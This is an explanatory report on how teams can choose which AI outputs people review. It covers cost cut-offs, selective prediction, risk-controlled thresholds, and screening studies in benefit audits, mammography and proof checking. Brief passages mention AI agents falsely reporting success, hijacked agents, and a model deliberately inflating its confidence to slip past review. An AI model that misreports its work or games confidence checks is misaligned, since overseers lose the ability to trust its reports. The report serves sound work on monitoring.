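- pass it unread, at an expected cost of p × C_miss
- block it unread, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm
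- send it to a perfect reviewer, at a cost of r.

Review is cheaper than passing when p is above r/C_miss, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − r/C_alarm. The team should therefore review an output when

r/C_miss < p < 1 − r/C_alarm.

This is closely related to Chow's rule, a classic result about when a classifier should decline to answer.

If a review costs 1, a miss 100 and a false alarm 5, people should review outputs with a fault probability between 1% and 80%:

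| Fault probability | Cost if passed | Cost if blocked | Net saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 4.98 | −0.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 25 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 95 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Review saves the most where an output has a 4.8% chance of a fault, the point at which passing and blocking have the same expected cost. This probability is C_alarm/(C_miss + C_alarm), or 5/105. Review saves less at a 50% chance of a fault, even though those outputs are harder to predict, because blocking them is clearly better than passing them and costs only 2.5 on average.

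Muric and Minton derive that when the two errors cost the same, the value of a perfect review is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so reviewers should read the outputs closest to 50%. With the unequal costs above, this would be a poor rule. A team with 1,000 outputs at 5%, another 1,000 at 50%, and time to review only 1,000 of them would save 3,750 by reviewing the first group and 1,500 by reviewing the second.

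The rule also works with a fixed budget. The team can raise r above the actual cost of a review until the number of outputs between the cut-offs matches the number it can read. The range shrinks to 3–40% at r = 3 and to 4–20% at r = 4. As r rises further, the range narrows towards 4.8%, and above r = 4.76 no review is worthwhile.

The lower cut-off depends on very small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. An output with a true fault probability of 2% is worth reviewing, but a checker that estimates it at 0.5% would let it through without review. The upper cut-off depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Near 80%, most outputs are faulty, and review can easily be worse than blocking them all if the reviewer releases even a few faulty ones.

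### Risk and review value

Park and colleagues tested a formula similar to the one above, but without the term for harmful reviews. They multiplied the chance that an answer was wrong by how fixable the error was and how serious it was, then divided by the cost of the review, which they set equal for all answers. The 720 answers came from public datasets of financial questions and scientific claims, and they planted five kinds of error in half of them. Wrong numbers were easy to fix because the right ones were in the source, while overstated claims were hard because the source might not show exactly how to reword them.

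They ranked the answers by estimated risk alone and by the full formula, using the same risk scores, and compared the results of 144 reviews:

| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers read | about 142 | 144 |
| Fixable wrong answers read | about 43 | about 102 |
| Share of wrong answers left unread | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Share of wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |

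The two rankings left almost the same share of wrong answers unread, since nearly every review under either ranking went to a wrong answer. But ranking by review value more than doubled the number of errors that could be fixed.

The size of this advantage depends on what a reviewer can do with a wrong answer. On the benchmark, a review counted only if the reviewer fixed an error using the available evidence. A reviewer who could withhold answers would have stopped about the same number of wrong answers under either ranking. For that reviewer, how likely an error is and how much harm it would do matter more than how easy it is to fix.

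The full formula also left more serious errors unread. When Park and colleagues weighted wrong answers by seriousness, the unread share rose from 55% to 67%. The formula favoured wrong numbers, which had the lowest weight, and selected none of the overstated claims, which counted double. The researchers chose the scores for seriousness and fixability themselves. When they raised both components of the fixability score by 0.2, the formula's advantage in corrected answers disappeared. A team using such a formula should therefore estimate fixability from its own review records.

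### Errors that flags can't reveal

A flag can save time by showing a reviewer where to look, but some errors leave nothing to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Under a 2025 law, states where wrong payments make up 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. They can lower this rate by having experienced staff check applications before paying.

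The simulation used real audit records from 2024, in which auditors had already identified the payment errors. It compared three ways to direct the reviewers:

- A statistical model, trained on earlier records, ranked cases by their risk of an error. Reviewers then searched parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part took 10 minutes, and they had a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
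- An AI system flagged specific discrepancies. Each flag took 5 minutes to check, and reviewers had an 80% chance of correcting a real error.
- In the combined approach, reviewers checked the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the cases without flags.

The flags came from a hypothetical AI system. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would catch 80% of the errors visible in the documents, such as a wrongly copied wage, but none of the errors that leave no trace there, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that 80% of the system's flags would be right.

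Of the 27 states and districts with error rates of at least 6%, the combined approach brought 26 below that level, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. In California, AI flags alone were enough, and reviews based on risk scores took about 10 times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags before reaching the target and could find the remaining errors only by searching unflagged cases.

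Much of this difference follows from the assumed review times and success rates. A flag leads to a corrected error 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), or once every 8 minutes of review. An ordinary search succeeds only once every 20 minutes, even in a part of a case that certainly contains an error. Better risk scores therefore didn't eliminate the difference. When the simulated reviewers knew exactly which cases contained errors, but not where, risk-based review still took three times as long as the combined approach. Raising the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80% similarly reduced the ratio of review times, from 7 to 2.8.

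AI flags alone could bring from 14 to all 27 places below the threshold, depending on whether the system could detect a narrow or broad set of errors. With the combined approach, the range narrowed to 25 to 27, because reviewers also searched unflagged cases. Flags were therefore a good guide to where to start, but an unflagged case could still contain a serious error.

The combined approach could also miss errors, because reviewers never searched the rest of a flagged case. This was one reason it failed in the District of Columbia. An alternative in which reviewers followed the risk ranking throughout and also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases succeeded in all 27 places, but it usually required more review.

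### Checking only part of an output

Reviewers can also save time by judging only some aspects of each output. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and had language models score every aspect. They asked which human judgments would most improve a prediction of the paper's average review score.

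For a single aspect, their rule in its simplest form gives a human judgment a value of

β² × Var(H⊥).

H⊥ is the part of the human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, Var(H⊥) is how much it varies between papers, and β is how strongly it affects the final score. If the AI always scores originality one point too high, a formula can subtract the point without human review. Asking a human is much more useful when the AI gives every paper the same score but human judgments range widely.

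This helps to explain why large disagreements between humans and AI were a poor guide to where review was needed. When reviewers judged two aspects chosen for having the largest predicted disagreement, the average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than under the rule. Choosing by β alone also did badly, often worse than choosing at random.

The rule did about as well with three human judgments as with all ten. For GPT-5-mini, one of the models, predictions using three judgments were off by 0.475 points on average, compared with 0.481 for all ten human judgments without the AI's scores and about 0.70 for the AI's scores alone. For every paper, the rule chose the strength of the evidence, originality and significance, so a fixed checklist of those three would have worked just as well. A team may therefore not need a system that chooses what to review for each output.

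The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the original reviews discussed it, so ethics explained little of the variation in scores. An ethical problem might still be decisive for a particular paper. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, whatever the rule selects, and fully review a random sample of papers. Always including ethics took one extra judgment and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

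No reviewers worked this way in the study. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, and the researchers used them to predict the scores in those same reviews, which probably made the predictions look too good. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores, judgments of three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement from all ten. The study doesn't show how much time this would save, because a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to judge even one aspect.

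### One reader or two

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening. For the other half, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more. They were told to call back women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

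Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give the workload and the number of cancers found:

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
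| Readings per cancer found | 181 | 419 |

Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group received a score of 10. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more harmless ones, so Gommers and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

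An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why the second reader was more useful for some examinations than for others. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, broke down the cancers found by AI score. The last column uses their rough assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour:

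| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about 33 minutes |

A second reader can add only the cancers the first reader missed, so a second reading adds fewer cancers than these averages suggest. In the lowest group, even if the first readers had missed as many cancers as they found, a perfect second reader would have had to read about 5,000 examinations for each missed cancer found.

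Examinations with the highest scores still needed human judgment. The radiologists called back 189 of the 490 women whose scores were in the top 1%. Of those called back, 136 had cancer, which is 28% of all 490. Calling back all 490 automatically would have meant tests for another 301 women.

The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from moving the second reader. Seeing the scores and the marked areas may also have helped the radiologists find more cancers. The trial took place in one Swedish screening programme with mostly experienced radiologists, and the results might differ elsewhere.

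A Spanish trial went further and left the lowest-risk examinations to the AI alone, while two radiologists read every other examination with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis (2026)* compared this approach with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers found rose by 15.2%, but the number of women called back rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

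Saving work at one stage of a review can create work at another. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of many studies, Roy, Sossavi and Molière found that using AI to decide which examinations need more readers consistently halved radiologists' workload. But replacing the second reader with AI could shift work to the people who settle disagreements. The time counted for a review therefore has to include any meetings, tests or corrections it leads to.

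## Selective prediction: letting the model withhold uncertain answers

In selective prediction, the model answers the cases where it is probably right and withholds its answer on the rest, which go to a person. A team that can't agree on how bad a miss or a false alarm is can still use this method if it knows what error rate it can tolerate or how many outputs its reviewers can read.

### Coverage and selective risk

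A selective classifier consists of a classifier, which produces an answer for every case, and a selection function, which determines whether the system uses or withholds that answer. Coverage is the share of cases where the system uses the answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them it has a 1% chance of being wrong, on 300 an 8% chance, and on 100 a 40% chance. If it decides the safest cases first, the results are:

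| Cases decided | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 90% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the model withheld answers at random, the curve would be flat at 7%. The better the model is at withholding its wrong answers, the lower the curve. Researchers often compare methods by the area under the curve, but a team that can review only a fixed number of answers uses just one point on the curve. With time for 100 reviews, this team would be at 90% coverage.

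### Chow's rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow showed that a recognition system should reject a case instead of guessing when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from rejecting the case.

Suppose the decision is whether an output is faulty, both kinds of error cost C, and a review costs r. If the probability of a fault is p, the best answer is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The system should therefore withhold its answer when

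r/C < p < 1 − r/C.

This is the earlier two-cut-off review rule with C_miss and C_alarm both equal to C. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, people should review every output with a fault probability between 10% and 90%. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, they should review none.

A team can use the same strategy without setting a penalty for withheld answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three versions of the problem. The first sets a penalty for each withheld answer. The second limits the selective risk (the average error on answered cases) and maximises coverage (the share of cases answered). The third fixes the coverage and minimises the selective risk. In all three, the best strategy is to rank cases by expected error, answer those with the lowest and withhold the rest, though the cut-off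 differs. A team that can review 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs can therefore fix its coverage at 90%.

A limit on selective risk applies to the average across decided cases, so some of those cases can be much riskier. With a 5% limit in the example above, the model could decide the 900 safest cases and 42 of the 100 hardest, picked at random. Those 42 answers would each have a 40% chance of being wrong, but the easy cases would keep the average just under 5%. A team that finds such answers unacceptable should limit the risk of each decided case instead.

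### The best score to threshold

These strategies need a score that ranks cases correctly. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best one from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. For a case with features x, the likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p(x | answer right) / p(x | answer wrong).

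The ratio is high for cases that are common among right answers and rare among wrong ones. According to the lemma, among rules that withhold the same share of right answers, the one that withholds the lowest-ratio cases lets through the fewest wrong answers.

An example shows why. Suppose one kind of case has 100 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while another has 100 right and 50 wrong. Withholding the first kind and using the second loses 100 right answers and lets through 50 wrong ones. Withholding the second kind instead loses the same number of right answers but lets through only 20 wrong ones. A rule that ignores the order of the likelihood ratios can be improved by a swap like this.

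A score only needs to rank the answers correctly. The probability that an answer is right rises with the likelihood ratio, so it ranks answers in the same order and works equally well as a score. Even an overconfident model can rank its answers perfectly, although its stated probabilities would give the wrong cut-offs in a cost formula.

A team can also build a score from the model's past errors. One of Heng and Soh's scores compares how close a new case is to cases the model got right with how close it is to cases the model got wrong. They found that their methods consistently beat existing scores on image and language tasks, including ones where the new inputs differed from the training data.

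### A low error rate that hides most of the danger

Selective risk combines false alarms and misses, which is a problem when faults are rare. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 outputs, 200 of them faulty, and withholds its verdict on 1,000:

| | Sound outputs | Faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 920 | 80 |
| Passed | 8,850 | 60 |
| Blocked | 30 | 60 |

The checker makes 90 mistakes in 9,000 decisions, so its selective risk is 1%. Yet it passes 60 of the 120 faulty outputs among those decisions, a miss rate of 50%. The selective risk stays low because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 74 to 1 and the false alarm rate is only 0.3%.

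Looking at the passed outputs alone doesn't reveal the problem either, because only 0.7% of them are faulty. Users can judge from that rate how far to trust a pass, but it doesn't measure what share of the faults the checker lets through.

Which faults to count depends on what is being measured. If reviewers catch all 80 faults sent to them, the whole system misses 60 of 200 faults, or 30%. The 50% figure covers only the 120 faults that the checker decided on itself, without human review.

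### Limiting both error rates

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, set a separate limit for each kind of error. Applied to a checker, their problem is to minimise the share of outputs sent to reviewers, subject to

P(blocked | sound and decided) ≤ α₁

P(passed | faulty and decided) ≤ α₂.

They proved that the best rule uses two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio between sound and faulty outputs. The checker passes outputs above the upper cut-off, blocks those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Outputs exactly at a cut-off may need a random choice. If the checker can pass or block every output while staying within both limits, the two cut-offs meet and no outputs need human review.

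The rule looks like the one based on costs, but the error limits now determine the cut-offs. It can also achieve lower error rates than any classifier that must decide every case. When sound and faulty outputs overlap, even a classifier that knows both distributions makes some errors, and the lowest possible rate is called the Bayes error. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) studies how many cases a classifier must withhold to get below this rate.

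The number of withheld cases can be large. In one of Rava and Gang's simulations, the scores of the two classes followed bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart. A classifier that decided every case and treated the classes equally would have an error rate of 15.9% in each. Lowering both rates to 10% requires withholding at least 19.4% of cases, and lowering them to 5% would require withholding about 43%.

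Those figures assume that both curves are known. When Rava and Gang's method instead set its cut-offs from 500 labelled examples of each class, it withheld 42.2% of cases to meet the 10% limits, more than twice the minimum. In return, it exceeded a limit in at most 0.5% of runs across the bell-curve simulations, although the design allowed 5%. An earlier method by Ndaoud and colleagues chose cut-offs whose observed errors just met the limits. It withheld fewer cases but exceeded at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, because it left no margin for an unrepresentative sample.

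Rava and Gang also tried their method on two real datasets. One covered 6,172 people in Florida, and the task was to predict who would have a recorded reoffence within two years. The other covered 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, and the task was to predict who would default the next month. The table gives the share of cases the method withheld:

| Limit on both error rates | Reoffending | Credit default |
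|---|---|---|
| 10% | not tested | 99.9% |
| 15% | not tested | 87.6% |
| 20% | 95.8% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 36.8% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 13.5% |

A team that could review only 10% of cases couldn't meet even the 30% limits on either dataset. More labelled examples would help a little, but the main remedy is a score that separates the two classes better. The reoffending score used only age, the number of earlier offences and the rating from COMPAS, an existing risk-assessment tool.

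### Setting a threshold from a sample

A threshold may look safe on a labelled sample only by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The team chooses a limit α on the error rate and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. For each threshold, the team assumes that the true error rate is at the limit and calculates how likely the model would be to make as few errors as it did on the sample. If that probability is low enough, the threshold passes.

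Suppose α is 5%, δ is 10%, and the model answers 200 of the labelled cases at a certain threshold. If its true error rate were 5%, it would make five errors or fewer about 6% of the time and six or fewer about 12% of the time. The threshold therefore passes with five errors but fails with six, even though six errors in 200 is an error rate of only 3%.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each must pass at 0.1%, which allows only one error in 200 answers. A less conservative option is to fix the order of the tests in advance, usually starting with the strictest threshold, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 10%.

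The second option can be useless if it tests the candidates in a poor order. When Rava and Gang applied it to the credit data, the first candidate failed in all 1,000 random splits, so the system withheld every answer. Their own method needs neither an order nor a correction for the number of candidates. It calculates the chance that a single reference sequence, in which each decision is wrong with a probability exactly at the limit, ever looks good enough to pass. Every pair of cut-offs that breaks the limit does at least as badly as this sequence, so one calculation covers them all.

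Conformal risk control is a closely related approach. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a team calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses almost the same method. Its proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, but its step-by-step algorithm leaves this out, so a team that copied the algorithm would lose the guarantee.

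In all these methods, δ is the chance that the labelled sample was misleading enough to produce a bad threshold, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

With δ at 5%, split equally between the two classes, Rava and Gang's method needs at least 35 labelled faults to establish a 10% limit on the miss rate and 366 to establish a 1% limit. If 2% of outputs are faulty, finding them would take about 1,750 and 18,300 random audits respectively. A sample of 1,000 random audits would find about 20 faults, which is too few to establish any limit below about 17%, even if the checker caught every one.

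### When the new cases are different

These guarantees require the labelled cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, so that if the two sets were shuffled together, nobody could tell better than chance which set a case came from. Random draws from an unchanging source meet this condition. Last month's outputs may not meet it if the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks has changed since. Outputs that reviewers picked because they looked suspicious don't meet it.

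The error calculations above also assume that cases are independent. If one bug produces ten nearly identical outputs, they count as ten cases but provide little more evidence than one.

A change in the mix of cases can alone push a model's selective risk above a set limit. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a model gets 4% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong. If 80% of the questions it answers are easy, its selective risk is 7.2%. If only half are easy, the risk is 12%, even though the model is no worse at either kind.

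Salem and colleagues measured this effect in three small language models answering school science questions, with a 10% limit and δ set to 5%. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials.

The single threshold also exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials even when the mix did not change. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small labelled sample, but the confidence bound they used is valid for small samples. A more likely cause is that their method picks the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. Chance variation in the test questions may also have contributed.

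Their solution is to set separate thresholds for different groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones, and require each group to meet the limit. In the trials where the mix of questions didn't change, two of the three models then never exceeded the limit, but their coverage fell, from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. A team that knows which kinds of output its checker handles badly can use those kinds as the groups if it has enough labelled examples of each.

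Rava and Gang's guarantee holds when the base rate changes, because it treats sound and faulty outputs separately. A team can collect examples of each separately, in any convenient proportion. The guarantee fails if the faults themselves change, for example because a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one.

### Language models that decline to answer

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a method that uses only prompts. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. The paper tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

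With the threshold at 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. The models withheld an average of about 100 answers each. When they had to answer every question, they got 31.3% of the questions they had withheld answers to wrong. A reviewer checking the withheld answers would therefore find an error in about one of every three, compared with one in eight for answers chosen at random.

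Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to about 11.5% of all questions, so the choice of which answers to withhold accounts for only about 2.6 points of the 4.2-point drop.

The threshold was also hard to adjust. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, but raising it to 0.9 lowered coverage by another six percentage points. The models' ratings were too tightly clustered for a team to match the number of referrals closely to its review budget.

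Flaws in the questions or the answer key may explain some of the remaining errors. Eight of the eleven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when they answered directly, which is surprisingly close for such different models. On 300 ordinary factual questions, five of the models reduced their wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions while still answering 83%.

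Better confidence scores make referrals more useful. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When the score was the average log-probability of the words in an answer, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning, 85% were wrong.

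These percentages aren't comparable with Şenol's 31.3%, because Zhang and colleagues' models made many more errors to begin with. On one set of questions, a model answered only the half it was most confident about and still got 46% of those wrong. If r₀ is the error rate without withholding, c the coverage and q the share of withheld answers that are wrong, the selective risk is

[r₀ − (1 − c)q] / c.

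This assumes the answers stay the same. The formula shows why selective risk can still be high despite a high q when r₀ is large.

Some developers instead train a model to decide when to decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that one such method, TruthRL, was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold, and 84% of the withheld answers were wrong. Its advantage came from giving better answers. When they trained the models only for accuracy and then withheld answers that fell below a threshold on a separate confidence score, the error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's for the same share of questions answered.

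The threshold also gives a team more control over its review load than a reward for declining does, because the team can move it whenever the number of available reviewers changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for declining, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. The confidence score may need retraining, however, because training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence a worse guide to their errors.

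### Errors the model is sure of

Withholding uncertain answers can't remove errors that the model makes with high confidence. Dong and Shinnou note that language models can invent answers without showing any uncertainty. In Şenol's study, about two-thirds of the errors remained after uncertain answers were withheld.

A properly tested threshold accounts for confident errors because they appear in the labelled sample. If the model gets 6% of even its most confident answers wrong, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, and the method should withhold everything. The guarantee limits how common confident errors are, but it doesn't show which outputs contain them. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the 60 missed faults are scattered among 8,910 passed outputs, so a reviewer reading those at random would find about one fault in every 150 outputs.

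A model can be confidently wrong about a case unlike anything it has seen. A score that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as one based on the distance to past cases, may catch more of these errors.

On one benchmark, the detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* caught most of the cases where AI agents falsely reported success. But when failures are rare, even a detector that ranks runs well can raise mostly false alerts, as the detector for hijacked agents did.

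Some confident errors have the same scores as right answers on every available measure, so their likelihood ratios are also the same and no threshold can separate them. A model that deliberately inflated its confidence could add to these errors. Finding them requires new information, such as the result of running the code or checking the original source. Random audits can still show how common they are.

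## Screening that holds one error rate low

Rava and Gang's method could keep both error rates under 10% on the credit data only by leaving 99.9% of the cases to people. A team that can't review that many can limit just one error rate and make the other as low as possible. The checker can then decide every case, because it can meet any limit on false alarms by flagging few enough outputs, or any limit on misses by flagging enough of them. This is the problem the Neyman-Pearson lemma originally solved, and the best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio.

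Screening should limit the error that does more harm each time it occurs and that nobody can correct later. The choice depends on how rare the faults are and what happens to an output after the verdict. Two systems from 2026, one for mathematical proofs and one for a coding agent's actions, start with opposite choices about which error to limit.

### Protecting rare proofs

OSVerify, Nie and colleagues' system for screening mathematical solutions, aims to minimise the miss rate m while keeping the false alarm rate f (the paper's "false negative rate") under a cap. It caps false alarms because no expert reads the solutions it rejects, whereas a miss wastes only one expert review.

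To measure the experts' workload, Nie and colleagues count the reviews needed for each valid solution found. Let b be the share of solutions that are invalid. A share bm of all solutions is invalid but passes, and a share (1 − b)(1 − f) is valid and passes. Experts read both groups, so the number of reviews per valid solution is

[bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)] / [(1 − b)(1 − f)] = 1 + bm / [(1 − b)(1 − f)].

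The 1 is the review of the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid solutions that experts read along the way. If 5% of solutions are valid and the false alarm rate is 5%, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20m.

The table applies it to 10,000 solutions, using miss rates from Putnam100, a benchmark of 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. In the voting method, the model judges each whole solution 16 times, and the solution fails if enough votes are against it.

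| | No checker | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 100% | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Valid solutions passed | 500 | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Invalid solutions passed | 9,500 | 5,852 | 2,812 | 988 |
| Reviews per valid solution | 20 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

Compared with voting, OSVerify roughly halves the experts' work, and the trained version cuts it by more than three-quarters. If only 1% of solutions were valid and the error rates stayed the same, experts would do about 65 reviews per valid solution with voting, 32 with OSVerify and 12 with the trained version.

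A tight limit on false alarms helps experts find more valid solutions only if they have time to review everything that passes. With the trained validator, 1,463 solutions pass under such a limit. A team with time for 1,000 reviews would find about 325 valid solutions and leave about 150 valid ones unread. Raising the limit to 10% lowers the miss rate to 7.7% and the number of reviews per valid solution to 2.6. The same team would then find about 380 valid solutions, even though the validator would reject 25 more valid ones.

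### Proposing errors, then checking them

OSVerify separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter:

1. A model called the proposer splits the solution into two parts at a suitable point, then splits each part again unless it is already a single step. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces to examine.
2. For each piece, the proposer reads the problem and the full solution, then lists specific errors in that piece and explains how each could invalidate the solution. When it examines the whole solution, it also looks for missing parts, such as a case that the proof never covers.
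3. A second model, the validator, receives one proposed error at a time, with the problem and the full solution. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this 16 times for each error.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. A solution with no proposed errors passes.

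The proposer can raise many doubtful errors because the validator filters them, but each proposed error is another chance to reject a valid proof. If the proposer raises four errors in a valid proof and the validator has a 1% chance of wrongly confirming each, the false alarm rate is about 4%.

The method assumes that a specific error is easier to judge than a whole proof. On a set of research-level solutions, gpt-oss-120b had a 68% chance of ranking a random invalid solution as more suspect than a random valid one. When it judged individual proposed errors, it had a 90% chance of ranking a serious error above a minor or imaginary one. However, GPT-6 Astra labeled the individual errors, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement between models.

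Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Voting's miss rate on Putnam100 stayed at about 60% when the number of whole-solution votes increased from 16 to 64. When each method could use about 128,000 tokens per solution, the miss rates were 59% for voting, 14% for OSVerify and 5% with the trained validator.

Nie and colleagues trained the validator with reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. They labeled any error proposed in a valid solution as not serious. They labeled an error in an invalid solution as serious if it received at least three of five votes for "serious" from a model given the reference answer.

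The benefits varied between benchmarks. These are the miss rates with gpt-oss-120b and a 5% cap on false alarms:

| Benchmark | Voting | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

Training helped most on Putnam100, probably because the training data included many other Putnam problems. On the research problems, even the trained version passed more than a third of invalid solutions. If 5% of solutions were valid, experts would still have to review 8.5 solutions to find each valid one. With GPT-5-mini instead of gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify lowered the miss rate from 57% to 40% on the research problems but only from 17% to 14% on Hard2Verify.

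With the rejection rate for valid solutions capped at 0%, the untrained gpt-oss-120b validator couldn't screen out any invalid solutions on Putnam100. All 16 votes were to reject at least one valid solution, so even requiring a unanimous vote would have broken the cap, and the validator had to pass everything. After training, it rejected 85.8% of the invalid solutions without rejecting a valid one.

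The researchers chose the thresholds for all these results on the same solutions they used for evaluation, so the results don't guarantee a 5% false alarm rate on new solutions. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% cap allows one false alarm. One in 35 is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

In a smaller test that is closer to real use, Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, allowing a 10% chance that the actual false alarm rate would exceed the 5% cap. This permitted at most one false alarm among the 100. Voting couldn't reject anything under this rule, because at least two of the valid solutions had all 16 votes against them. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Its advantage over voting therefore doesn't depend on choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

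The researchers also used OSVerify with stronger models on current mathematics. It found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints they checked. Human experts confirmed the errors, but the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also screened attempts at three open conjectures, and experts later confirmed proofs of all three. These results show that the method can find real errors and pass valid proofs, but not how many valid proofs it rejected.

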